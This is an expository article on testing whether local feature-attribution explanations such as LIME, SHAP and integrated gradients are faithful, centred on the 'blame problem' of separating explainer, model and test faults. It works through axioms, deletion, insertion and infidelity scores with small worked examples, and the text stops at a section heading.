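# Testing whether local explanations are faithful, and the problem of blaming the explainer for what the model does

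## What a local explanation claims about a model

A local explanation states which parts of the input produced one prediction by a machine-learning model, and usually how much each part contributed. For a model that scores loan applicants, an explanation might attribute most of an applicant's score to existing debts and a little to age. Over the past decade, researchers have proposed dozens of methods for producing such explanations and many tests of whether the explanations are accurate. The results are hard to interpret because a bad result can come from the explanation method, the model or the test itself. In *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, Akhavan Rahnama (2023) coined the term "blame problem" for the uncertainty over whether the method or the model is at fault.

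### Attributions and baselines

Here, a model is a trained function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns a score, such as the probability that a photograph shows a dog. The input consists of features, such as the columns of a table, the words of a text, or the pixels or patches of an image. An explainer is a method that produces explanations, most commonly attributions, which are lists of numbers with one entry per feature. A positive entry means that the feature raised the score, a negative entry means that it lowered the score, and zero means that it contributed nothing. A local explanation covers a single input, so the same feature can get a large number for one input and zero for another.

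Even for a linear model, $f(x)=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_dx_d$, a feature's contribution depends on a choice of baseline. Taking the contribution of feature $i$ to be $\beta_ix_i$ means comparing the feature's actual value with zero, and what zero stands for may be arbitrary. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a linear model that uses a person's height, weight and gender. If the data code men as 0, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0. If the data instead code men as 1, and the model is adjusted so that every prediction stays the same, the same man's gender gets −10.

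The baseline is the set of reference values that stand in for removed features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists common choices, including all zeros, the dataset average, random training examples and, for images, a blurred copy. Averaging removes the coding problem in the gender example, but the average of a gender column describes a person who is half male and half female, and no such person is in the data. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) treats the freedom to choose a baseline as partly an advantage. For a rejected loan applicant, one can pick a baseline of the same age, so the attribution covers only things the applicant could change. Readers who do not know the baseline can learn little from the attributions.

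### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs only the model's outputs for chosen inputs and not its inner workings. LIME assumes that even a very complicated model may be close to linear in the neighbourhood of one input. It works like this:

1. Describe the input as a row of on/off switches, one per word of a text or one per patch of an image.
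2. Make several thousand perturbed copies by switching off random subsets, which means deleting the words or greying out the patches.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the scores.
4. Give each copy $z$ a weight that shrinks with its distance $D$ from the original, $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ sets how wide the neighbourhood is.
5. Fit a linear model $g$ to the recorded scores by minimising $\sum \pi_x(z)\,(f(z)-g(z'))^2$, where $z'$ is the copy's row of switches, and allow at most $K$ non-zero coefficients so that a person can read the result.

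The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe the slightly different procedure that the software uses by default for tables of numbers. It divides each feature's range into bins, four by default, and draws each copy by picking a bin at random for every feature. A switch is on when the copy falls in the same bin as the original. They proved that, with enough copies and no limit on the number of coefficients, the explanation of a linear model is proportional to the model's own coefficients, and features that the model does not use get zero. They also found that for models built from rectangular regions, such as decision trees, the procedure creates artifacts that can mislead, and that some choices of neighbourhood width make a coefficient cancel out.

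Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged limits to their method. If the model curves sharply even close to the input, no short linear summary will be accurate. Switching patches of an image on and off also cannot reveal why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

### SHAP, and the larger of two features

*From XAI to Stories* (2026) describes LIME and SHAP as the two most widely adopted ways of explaining an existing black-box model. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. The features play the part of the members. Start with every feature removed, then add them one at a time in some order, and note how much the output changes as each one arrives. Do this for every possible order. A feature's attribution is its average change. In symbols,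 with $v(S)$ for the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present and $M$ for the number of features,

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\,\not\ni\, i}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ arrive before $i$.

The attributions always add up to the difference between the model's output at $x$ and its output with everything removed. Lundberg and Lee argued that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive form that also satisfy a consistency condition, which requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is present. This result holds only once $v(S)$ is defined, which requires deciding what it means to remove a feature. Sundararajan and Najmi catalogue several definitions in use and show that they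 lead to very different attributions. The simplest is to set removed features to their baseline values.

The number of orders also grows factorially with the number of features, so in practice software estimates the average. One such method, Kernel SHAP, uses LIME's regression with weights that Lundberg and Lee derived so that the fit returns Shapley values.

The model $f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)$, which returns the larger of two features, is a simple example that later sections reuse. Its output is 1 at the input (1,1) and 0 at the baseline (0,0), so there is 1 unit to divide between the two features.

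| Order of adding | Change when $x_1$ arrives | Change when $x_2$ arrives |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | 1 | 0 |
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The SHAP attribution is (1/2, 1/2), which adds up correctly and treats the two identical features equally. But removing $x_1$ alone changes nothing, since $\max(0,1)$ is still 1, and the same is true of $x_2$. Only removing both changes the output. This is an interaction, an effect that depends on the features together. Nothing in the model assigns half of that effect to each feature, so the equal split is a convention, though a very natural one.

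LIME can give other numbers for the same prediction. Suppose it uses each of the four on/off copies once, with no limit on coefficients, and every switched-off feature multiplies a copy's weight by $r$. The least-squares fit then gives each feature a coefficient of $r/(1+r)$. The coefficient is 1/2 if all copies count equally ($r = 1$), 1/5 if $r$ is 1/4, and close to 0 if only the nearest copies count. Coefficients near 0 describe well what happens when one feature is missing, and coefficients of 1/2 describe how the total divides between the two features, so it would be odd to call either answer a mistake.

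Lundberg and Lee put a similar puzzle to 52 people. Three men together earn a dollar for each question that the best of them gets right. They score 5, 4 and 0, so they earn \$5. The Shapley rule pays them \$3, \$2 and nothing, and the participants' divisions agreed with SHAP much more than with the other methods tested. This is decent evidence that people find the convention reasonable, but it doesn't show that the convention is a fact about the maximum function.

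### Gradients, and two meanings of sensitivity

Some explainers need the model's derivatives, so they cannot be used on models such as tree ensembles. The simplest uses the gradient at the input, which is the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows how this can fail, using a one-feature model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit, even though the output is 1 only because the feature moved from a baseline of 0.

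Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In practice, 20 to 300 points along the line are usually enough to approximate the integral. The attributions add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, as SHAP's do with the same baseline, but the shares can differ. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of its two features, the input is (1,3) and the baseline is (0,0). Integrated gradients give the whole output of 1 to the first feature, because it is the smaller one all along the line. The Shapley rule gives 1/2 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two answers "somewhat subjective".

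The flat-model example breaks a rule that they named Sensitivity: if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. Unfortunately the literature also uses the word for something unrelated. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure how far an explanation can move when the input moves by no more than a small radius $r$:

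$$\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\|\Phi(f,y)-\Phi(f,x)\|,$$

where $\Phi(f,x)$ is the attribution at $x$. This quantity is explanation sensitivity, and low values, also known as stability, are usually considered good. An explainer that returned zeros for every input would have the best possible explanation sensitivity. It would also violate the Sensitivity axiom for any model whose output depends on its input at all.

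### Faithful, plausible, true to the data

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately represents the model's behaviour for a given input, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that confusing the two is dangerous. In its example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the model, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. It is easy to build such a system by accident, because a text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce fluent reasons that may have nothing to do with the model. The paper also argues for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any summary of a complicated model loses something. One numerical measure is Yeh and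 colleagues' infidelity, the average squared difference between the output changes an attribution predicts and the model's actual output changes.

When features are correlated, the meaning of a SHAP value also depends on how the method replaces removed features. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, but not body mass index (BMI). They then computed SHAP values in two ways. The first replaces removed features without regard to the remaining ones. It gives BMI zero, which is correct if the question is what the model uses. The second fills in removed features with values that are likely given the remaining ones. It gives BMI credit because BMI is informative about waist measurement, which the model does use.

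Chen and colleagues think the choice should depend on the purpose, and their experiments support this. For simulated loan applicants, changing the features ranked highest by the model-focused version lowered the predicted risk of default far more than changing those ranked highest by the data-focused version. In a search for the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined a simulated drug response, the data-focused version found more of the right ones. Because faithfulness as defined above is about the model, the data-focused version may score worse on a test of faithfulness for doing what its users wanted. The drawback of the model-focused version is that it runs the model on combinations of values that could never occur.

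### Why nobody can look up the right attribution

Researchers usually cannot test an explainer of a complex model by comparing its numbers with the correct ones, because they have no list of correct ones. Akhavan Rahnama argues that expecting such a list is contradictory, since if researchers could extract the true importance of each feature from a black box, it would not be a black box and they would not need the explainer. Having the code does not help much. An engineer can print every parameter of a deep network and still be unable to trace one feature's effect through the enormous number of operations.

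Complexity is only part of the problem. The larger-of-two model is fully visible in one line, but it has no unique attribution until someone chooses a baseline and a rule for sharing interactions. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no feature-attribution method is free of assumptions, which seems right. Some errors remain errors under any reasonable convention, such as crediting a feature the model never reads when the question is what the model uses, but many disagreements between explainers do not involve such errors.

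People often have good reason to rely on local explanations. A lender may owe a rejected applicant an explanation. A developer may want to know whether a model with excellent test accuracy has learned the task or relies on a spurious feature, one that goes with the right answer in the training data but won't elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. The explanation pointed to words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 69.0% for a version trained on data cleaned of such features.

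They also deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 people trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), audits with explainers have repeatedly found such shortcuts in highly accurate models.

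A recent experiment casts doubt on these successes. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions, with a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on none. The networks from the first condition relied on the watermark, since their area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of accuracy, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark no longer went with the class. But all five explainers tested, including integrated gradients, highlighted the watermark in test images regardless of how the network had been trained. The watermark's presence explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance its area received, while whether it had predicted the class in training explained at most 3%. A developer using any of the five could not have inferred from a brightly highlighted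 watermark that the network depended on it. The study did not test LIME, so the result does not directly apply to it.

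## The blame problem stated and examined

The watermark experiment could provide evidence against the explainers because Clark and colleagues had trained the networks themselves and checked which ones relied on the watermark. People who test an explainer on an ordinary model rarely know what the model relies on, and have only a score to judge the explainer by.

### How the problem got its name

Sundararajan and colleagues ran into this difficulty in 2017 when evaluating integrated gradients. One option was to alter the pixels with the highest attributions and measure how far the model's score dropped. But the altered images can look unnatural, and the score may drop only because the network never saw such images in training. Another option was to measure how much of the attribution falls inside a box drawn by people around the object. This penalises an explainer whenever the model uses the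 surroundings, as it may have done with a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf. They reported that no empirical test they could think of distinguished between artifacts of perturbing the data, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method. They turned instead to axioms, general rules that any good method should obey.

Part of the idea is older. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, proposed an explainer based on Shapley values seven years before SHAP, and they deliberately tried it on some bad models. One was a neural network that they had allowed to overfit a dataset in which no feature was related to the label. It was right half the time, no better than guessing. Nobody could learn about the data from explanations of its predictions, but those explanations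 would reveal what the network had learned, "which is the purpose of an explanation method". So an explanation that looks absurd may accurately describe what a bad model has learned.

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, used similar observations to criticize how researchers evaluate explainers. They described three traps: assuming that the model reasons as people do, treating one attribution method as the ground truth for judging another, and calling an explainer unreliable because its output changes, when the model's reasoning may have changed too.

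Akhavan Rahnama, who named the problem in 2023, wrote that, to the author's knowledge, no earlier study had highlighted it. The 2017 paper appears to contradict this. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023) repeated the point about boxes, that high attributions in irrelevant areas may come from a poor explainer or a flawed model, and that it is hard to tell which. Both this account and Akhavan Rahnama's definition leave out the test, which can go wrong even when the explainer and the model are fine.

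### The argument and its reach

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A score depends on the explainer, the model and the test.
2. For a complex model, nobody knows the correct attribution.
3. So a bad score alone cannot show which of the three went wrong.

*Normalized AOPC* (2024) supports the first premise with a calculation on two linear models, whose correct attributions follow from their formulas. It scores these attributions by removing features and recording the change in output. The model that relies on fewer features gets better scores, even though both models' attributions are correct. Two further models, which combine features with logical operations, show that the best score any attribution can reach also depends on how the features interact.

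The second premise is the difficulty from the previous section, which *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) calls the "paradox of explanation evaluation".

The conclusion follows, but it doesn't make the three possible causes of a bad score equally likely. Akhavan Rahnama writes that, after features are removed, a wrong prediction by the model is "equally probable" as the source of a bad score, but gives no evidence that the probabilities are equal. Outside knowledge can also make one cause more or less likely. For instance, if the best possible attribution would have scored just as badly on the same model and input, the score is no evidence against the explainer.

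Akhavan Rahnama sorts the tests into five families and argues that the problem affects all but one. The table splits the robustness family into deletion and stability measures. Its last column lists what must be true of the model before a bad score can count against the explainer.

| Kind of test | What a good explanation should do | What the test takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Rank highest the features whose removal changes the output most | The model gives sensible outputs when features are missing |
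| Stability | Change little when the input changes little | The model itself behaves smoothly near the input |
| Planted features in synthetic data | Match the importance that experimenters built into the data | The model learned to use those features |
| Model randomisation | Change when experimenters scramble the model's weights | Scrambling really altered how the model works |
| Human judges | Let people predict the model's output, or resemble human reasons | People understand the task, and the model solves it as they do |
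| Interpretable models | Match the importance in the model's own formula | Nothing about what the model learned, since the formula is known |

The last row is the exception. Akhavan Rahnama considers it the most principled approach, although success on a simple model may not carry over to a complex one.

In several of these rows, "blaming the model" is an odd description because the model may have done nothing wrong. Ju and colleagues trained a question-answering model that reads a passage and picks one of several options. It reached 65.7% accuracy. When they replaced every question with an empty string, the model still gave its original answer 64.0% of the time. People would consider the question essential, so for many of these items an explanation that gave it almost no weight would look wrong to human judges, but it might well be right about the model. A test based on their judgment rests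 on the false assumption that the model uses the same reasons people do.

Ju and colleagues also tested the assumption behind stability scores. They built a two-stage sentiment classifier. The first stage selects about a fifth of the words in a film review, and the second classifies the review using only those words. The selection therefore shows what information the prediction rests on, without any explainer. They then searched for rewordings that kept the meaning and the predicted label. With 10% of the words replaced, 31.8% of the reviews had a rewording for which the classifier selected none of the same words, even counting synonyms as identical. An explainer that returned the same attributions for both versions would have been wrong. Because the search targeted worst cases, the result doesn't show how often reasoning shifts under ordinary rewording, but stability tests often use deliberate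 searches too. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, draw a similar lesson for images and propose comparing explanations only between inputs for which the model gives nearly the same output.

### The bird with its body hidden

Akhavan Rahnama's main illustration is a photograph of an indigo bunting, a small bird, which a ResNet (a common type of image-recognition network) identifies correctly. Suppose that LIME gives most of the credit to the patches that cover the bird's body. The test hides those patches and runs the network again. The network still predicts a bird, so LIME appears to have been wrong. Akhavan Rahnama thinks this verdict is unfair because LIME was correct about the body and the network was at fault, as an "inaccurate oracle", a source of answers that the test should not have trusted.

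This diagnosis faces a serious objection. A faithfulness test runs the network to find out what the network does, and the output for the altered photograph shows that, however little of the bird remains. The network may be inaccurate about birds, but the test doesn't measure its accuracy. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's overfitted network likewise illustrates that a faithful explanation has to report what the model does, right or wrong. The claim that LIME was correct about the body also needs an argument. People would recognise a bunting by its body, which makes the explanation plausible, but it may still be unfaithful.

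The result has at least three possible causes. The network may be able to make the prediction from either the body or whatever remains visible without it, such as the background or the outline of the missing patches. Or the network may ignore the body, in which case LIME is wrong. Or the altered photograph may be so unlike the training images that the network's output for it is more or less arbitrary.

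LIME's procedure helps somewhat in choosing between them. LIME hides random patches in copies of the photograph, and it gives the body a large weight only if the score tended to be lower in copies where the body was hidden, usually along with other patches. If the network ignored the body, LIME would be unlikely to give it a large weight, except through sampling noise. Redundant evidence would produce both a large weight for the body and no change in the score when only the body is hidden. In that case, LIME and the network may both be fine, and the test removed too little. One could check by hiding the surroundings alone, and then the surroundings and the body together, although those photographs would be even stranger.

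A smaller difficulty is that an unchanged label doesn't imply an unchanged score. The probability of "indigo bunting" could fall from 0.99 to 0.50 and still be the highest. The deletion measure that Akhavan Rahnama defines uses the change in the score, so LIME might have done better on it than the unchanged label suggests.

### Redundancy in the larger-of-two model

We know exactly what the model $\max(x_1,x_2)$ computes at the input (1,1). Deleting either feature alone changes nothing, so a test that deletes the top-ranked feature and records the change gives every attribution a score of 0, the worst possible. The attribution (0, 0) correctly predicts the result of each single deletion but leaves the whole output of 1 unexplained. Any attribution that adds up to 1 must be wrong about at least one of the two deletions. It makes no sense to blame the explainer for this, or the model, which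 is only computing a maximum.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko used practically the same example in 2010. The logical expression "1 OR 1" equals 1. Masking either value alone leaves the result certain to be 1, so both values seem irrelevant, which they call an incorrect explanation. They were criticising two earlier explainers that perturbed one feature at a time, but a test that deletes one feature at a time does the same calculation, so it makes the same mistake.

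Ju and colleagues generalise this point. A deletion test is itself an attribution method, because it assigns importance to features by removing them and observing the output. If the test deletes a single word, the method is called leave-one-out. An explainer that does well on such a test resembles leave-one-out, and how far that counts as faithfulness depends on how good leave-one-out is.

### Three complaints about the model

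Someone who blames the model for a bad score may mean any of three things, and only some of them excuse the explainer.

*The model is wrong about the world.* This matters when a test compares the explanation with the data or with human opinion. It doesn't excuse an explanation that fails a test against the model's behaviour, because a bad model can have a perfect explanation. Štrumbelj and Kononenko explained predictions for a standard artificial dataset in which the label is 1 if the first two features are equal or the fifth feature is 1. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as independent given the label, cannot learn the equality rule, and it misclassified their example. An explanation that credited the equality rule would have matched the data but been wrong about how the classifier made its prediction.

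*The model behaves oddly on off-distribution inputs.* Such inputs are common. In *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, Akhavan Rahnama and Boström (2019) compared LIME's altered copies of each of 717 newsgroup posts with the most similar posts in the training data. With samples of 20, the two sets differed significantly in distribution for all 717 posts. The classifier's outputs on the two sets differed significantly for 72% of the posts with samples of 20, and for all of them with samples of 200. For photographs, the altered copies differed from training images of the same class in every case once the samples contained at least five images. The photograph comparison is harsh, since near-copies of one photograph would differ as a group from a varied sample of its class even if each copy looked natural. A difference in distribution also doesn't show that the model's outputs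 are meaningless. Still, if an explanation is supposed to describe how the model treats realistic inputs, odd behaviour on unrealistic ones is a reason to distrust both the test and LIME, which learns from such inputs.

*The test and the explanation measure different things.* In the larger-of-two model, SHAP's value of 1/2 for each feature is that feature's contribution averaged over the orders in which the features can be added. It doesn't predict what happens when one feature is removed, so a single deletion cannot refute it. Sarpong and Commey attribute failures of explainers in general to people using a method to answer a question it was not designed for. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't help a user who needed an answer to that question. If two debts are each enough to get a loan application rejected, an applicant who pays off one of them because it had a large SHAP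 value will be rejected again.

The phrase "inaccurate oracle" conflates the first two complaints. LIME's faithfulness doesn't depend on whether the network is right about the bird. But it is reasonable to ask whether the network's output for a photograph with missing patches tells us anything about how it treats normal photographs, and we can't settle that from the fact that the label stayed the same. If the label stayed the same because the evidence was redundant, the third complaint is the one that applies.

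### Comparing explainers on the same model

Researchers often only want to know which of several explainers is best. They can find out by running all of them on the same model, with the same inputs and the same test. Because the model is the same for every explainer, it cannot by itself account for a difference between them. This is a good reply to the simplest form of the blame problem, and most evaluations work this way.

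It does not measure absolute quality, however. *XAI-Units* (2025) notes that, without known correct attributions, the usual metrics give only a rough indication of how a method performs relative to its competitors, so the winner may still be poor. More troublingly, a test may favour one explainer over another for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. In the larger-of-two model, the winner depends on how many features the test deletes, even when the model and input stay the same. SHAP gives each feature 1/2, and LIME with the narrow neighbourhood from the earlier example gives each 1/5. Deleting one feature does not change the output, so the squared error is 1/4 for SHAP and 1/25 for LIME, and LIME wins. Deleting both changes the output by 1. SHAP predicts exactly that, while LIME predicts 2/5, for a squared error of 9/25, so SHAP wins.

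Ju and colleagues produced the same kind of reversal on a real sentiment classifier with 86.4% accuracy. They compared leave-one-out with two other explainers, Marg and HEDGE. Marg averages over the words that a language model predicts are likely in a given place, and HEDGE scores a span of text by replacing the other words with blank padding. The three tests in the table differ in how they alter the sentence, and a higher score is better.

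| How the test alters the sentence | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes important words | **0.541** | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replaces important words with likely ones | 0.378 | **0.391** | 0.324 |
| Pads out unimportant words | 0.935 | 0.928 | **0.978** |

Each explainer wins on the test that most resembles its own procedure. So even when the model is held fixed, a poor score could be the fault of either the explainer or the test. The table doesn't show that every published comparison is an artifact, because the margins in the second row are small and Ju and colleagues designed the third test to favour HEDGE. How serious the problem is depends on the kind of test.

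### What axioms settle

Axioms avoid the blame problem where they apply, because a proof about all possible models, or about one model written out in full, involves no unknown network and no doubtful data. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, two explainers that pass the output score backwards through the network to the input, can give different attributions for two networks whose outputs agree on every input. This violates an axiom they call Implementation Invariance. Anyone who accepts the axiom can confidently blame the explainers. Someone studying how a particular network works internally might not accept it, since two networks can compute the same function in different ways.

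Sundararajan and colleagues list other axioms. A feature that the function does not depend on must get zero. The attributions must add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline. If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions must be the same weighted sum of theirs. According to a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, only path methods always satisfy these three rules together with Implementation Invariance. Path methods accumulate the gradient along a route from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that integrated gradients, which takes the straight route, is the only path method that also gives equal credit to features with identical roles and values.

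They point out that this answer is not unique if a method may average over several routes, because the Shapley rule then satisfies all the axioms as well. The two methods that disagreed about the smaller-of-two model therefore both pass, and the axioms give no basis for choosing between them.

The axioms do not determine the baseline either, so correct applications of the Shapley rule can give different answers for the same prediction. For the larger-of-two model at (1,1) with a baseline of (0,0), equal treatment and adding up are enough to give each feature 1/2. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's "1 OR 1" is the same function for values of 0 and 1. They also used the Shapley rule, but averaged over the possible values of a removed feature instead of setting it to zero. With both values unknown, the expected output is 3/4, which leaves only 1/4 to divide, so each feature gets 1/8.

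Some users have reason to reject an axiom. The data-focused version of SHAP violates the axiom about irrelevant features, yet it was the better version for finding genes. An explainer can also satisfy every axiom without giving developers the information they want. Integrated gradients satisfies all the axioms above, yet it was among the explainers that failed in the watermark experiment.

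## Scoring an explanation by changing the input

The axioms don't narrow the choice to one explainer, so researchers usually compare explainers by experiment. A common experiment changes the input, runs the model again and checks whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe such tests in terms of three choices: which changed inputs to try, which response by the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number. The choice of inputs matters a great deal when deciding whether the explainer or the model is to blame.

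In the formulas below, $x_{\setminus S}$ is the input with the features in $S$ removed, $x_S$ is the input with only those features kept, and $S_k$ contains the $k$ features that the explanation ranks highest.

### Removing features in order of importance

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, proposed a score for heatmaps, which are attributions drawn over an image. They divided each image into squares of 9 × 9 pixels, ranked the squares by the heatmap, and replaced them with random pixels one after another, starting with the most important. After each replacement they recorded how far the score of the predicted class had fallen. The average fall is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

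$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\bigl[f(x)-f(x_{\setminus S_k})\bigr].$$

The experiments used $L=100$ squares, which cover 15.7% of an image, and averaged over 5,040 images from each of three datasets. Layer-wise relevance propagation got the highest AOPC on all three. Gradient heatmaps scored poorly, and on one dataset they scored lower than a random order.

Samek and colleagues gave two reasons for the poor result. First, the images in that dataset differed from the network's training images, so the gradients described a region where the network had not learned sensible behaviour. Second, gradients show which small changes would make an image look more or less like a car to the network, whereas the test is about which parts of the image make it look like a car now. If the second reason explains the result, the low AOPC is not evidence that the gradients were wrong about the network.

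Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced two similar scores, deletion and insertion. Deletion sets pixels to zero, most important first, and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. A good explanation makes the curve drop early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order, and a larger area is better.

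The two scores fill in missing pixels differently. Insertion restores pixels onto a blurred image, which reduces the risk that an oval patch on plain grey may look like a balloon to the network. Blurring doesn't work for deletion, because a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours sharp heatmaps, while insertion favours spread-out ones, which bring in secondary evidence sooner. The paper uses this difference to explain why the RISE explainer does so well on insertion while the paper's own explainer leads on deletion.

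### Selecting features instead of ranking them

For text, an explanation is often a rationale, meaning a set of words without any numbers attached. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language models, scores a rationale $R$ in two ways:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus R}),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(x_R).$$

High comprehensiveness means that removing the selected words weakens the prediction. Low sufficiency is, confusingly, the good result, and means that the selected words are enough on their own. To score an attribution, testers take its top-ranked words as the rationale, often averaging over several rationale lengths. If they average over every possible length, comprehensiveness is AOPC with words in place of squares, except that AOPC also includes the starting step, before anything is removed. Sufficiency is then the same calculation with the lowest-ranked words removed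 first.

A rationale can get the best score on sufficiency and the worst on comprehensiveness, or the reverse. Take the model $\max(x_1,x_2)$ at (1,1), with a baseline of (0,0), and a rationale that contains one feature. Keeping only that feature leaves the output at 1, so sufficiency is 0, the best possible. Removing it also leaves the output at 1, so comprehensiveness is 0, the worst possible for this model. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$, the same rationale gets the worst sufficiency and the best comprehensiveness. In both cases, choosing the other feature would give the same scores, so the scores depend on how the model combines its features and not on how well the rationale was chosen.

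*OpenXAI* (2022), a toolkit for evaluating explainers, adds noise to features instead of removing them. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) is the average absolute change in the output when the tester adds random noise to the top $k$ features. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) is the same measure with noise added to all the other features, and a smaller gap is better. Testers report each score as the area under its curve across all values of $k$. Because both scores use absolute changes, a feature that lowers the output counts as much as one that raises it, whereas AOPC and comprehensiveness increase only when the output falls.

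A good PGI or PGU score doesn't guarantee a good explanation. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) applied both scores to adversarial models built to make LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations. PGU failed to distinguish the genuine explanation from spurious ones in 7 cases out of 10, and PGI failed in 3. The paper attributes these failures to how closely the scores match what LIME and SHAP optimise, which means that a model built to distort the explanations also distorts the scores. So the blame problem applies to good scores too, since a test that shares an explainer's weakness can give a wrong explanation a good score.

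### Checking the sizes of the attributions

All the scores so far use only the ranking of the features. Attributions of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.51, 0.49) therefore get identical results, although the first puts most of the weight on one feature and the second splits it almost evenly. Two other scores use the attribution values themselves.

To compute faithfulness correlation, the tester picks random sets of features, all of the same size, and removes each set from the input in turn. The score is the correlation, across sets, between the sum of a set's attributions and the fall in output when it is removed. Multiplying every attribution by ten doesn't change the score, so it measures only whether their relative sizes are right. The correlation is undefined if the output changes by the same amount for every set. This happens in the larger-of-two model at (1,1) with sets of one feature, because removing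 either feature alone doesn't change the output.

Yeh and colleagues' infidelity checks absolute sizes as well. Let $I$ be a perturbation, which is a list of the amounts that the tester subtracts from the features, and let $D=f(x)-f(x-I)$ be the resulting output change. The attribution $\phi$ predicts a change of $I^\top\phi$, which is the sum of each feature's attribution times the amount subtracted. In symbols, infidelity is

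$$\text{INFD}(\phi)=E\bigl[(I^\top\phi-D)^2\bigr].$$

The tester chooses which perturbations to average over. In this formula, $\phi_i$ is the effect per unit of feature $i$. SHAP and integrated gradients give total effects, so a tester must either divide each one by its feature's distance from the baseline or rewrite the perturbations as on/off switches. At (1,1) with a baseline of (0,0), the per-unit and total effects are equal because each feature is one unit from its baseline.

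| Score | Formula | Better | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC | average of $f(x)-f(x_{\setminus S_k})$ | High | Ranking first the features whose removal lowers the output fast |
| Deletion | area under $f(x_{\setminus S_k})$ | Low | The same, for pixels set to zero |
| Insertion | area under $f(x_{S_k})$ | High | Ranking first the features that restore the output |
| Comprehensiveness | $f(x)-f(x_{\setminus R})$ | High | Selecting features the prediction cannot do without |
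| Sufficiency | $f(x)-f(x_R)$ | Low | Selecting features that are enough for the prediction |
| PGI | average $\lvert f(x)-f(x')\rvert$, noise on $S_k$ | High | Ranking highly the features that move the output either way |
| PGU | average $\lvert f(x)-f(x')\rvert$, noise on the rest | Low | Ranking low only the features that hardly move it |
| Faithfulness correlation | correlation of $\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i$ with $f(x)-f(x_{\setminus S})$ | High | Sums of attributions that rise and fall with the output changes |
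| Infidelity | $E[(I^\top\phi-D)^2]$ | Low | Predicting the size of every output change |

### How infidelity splits in two

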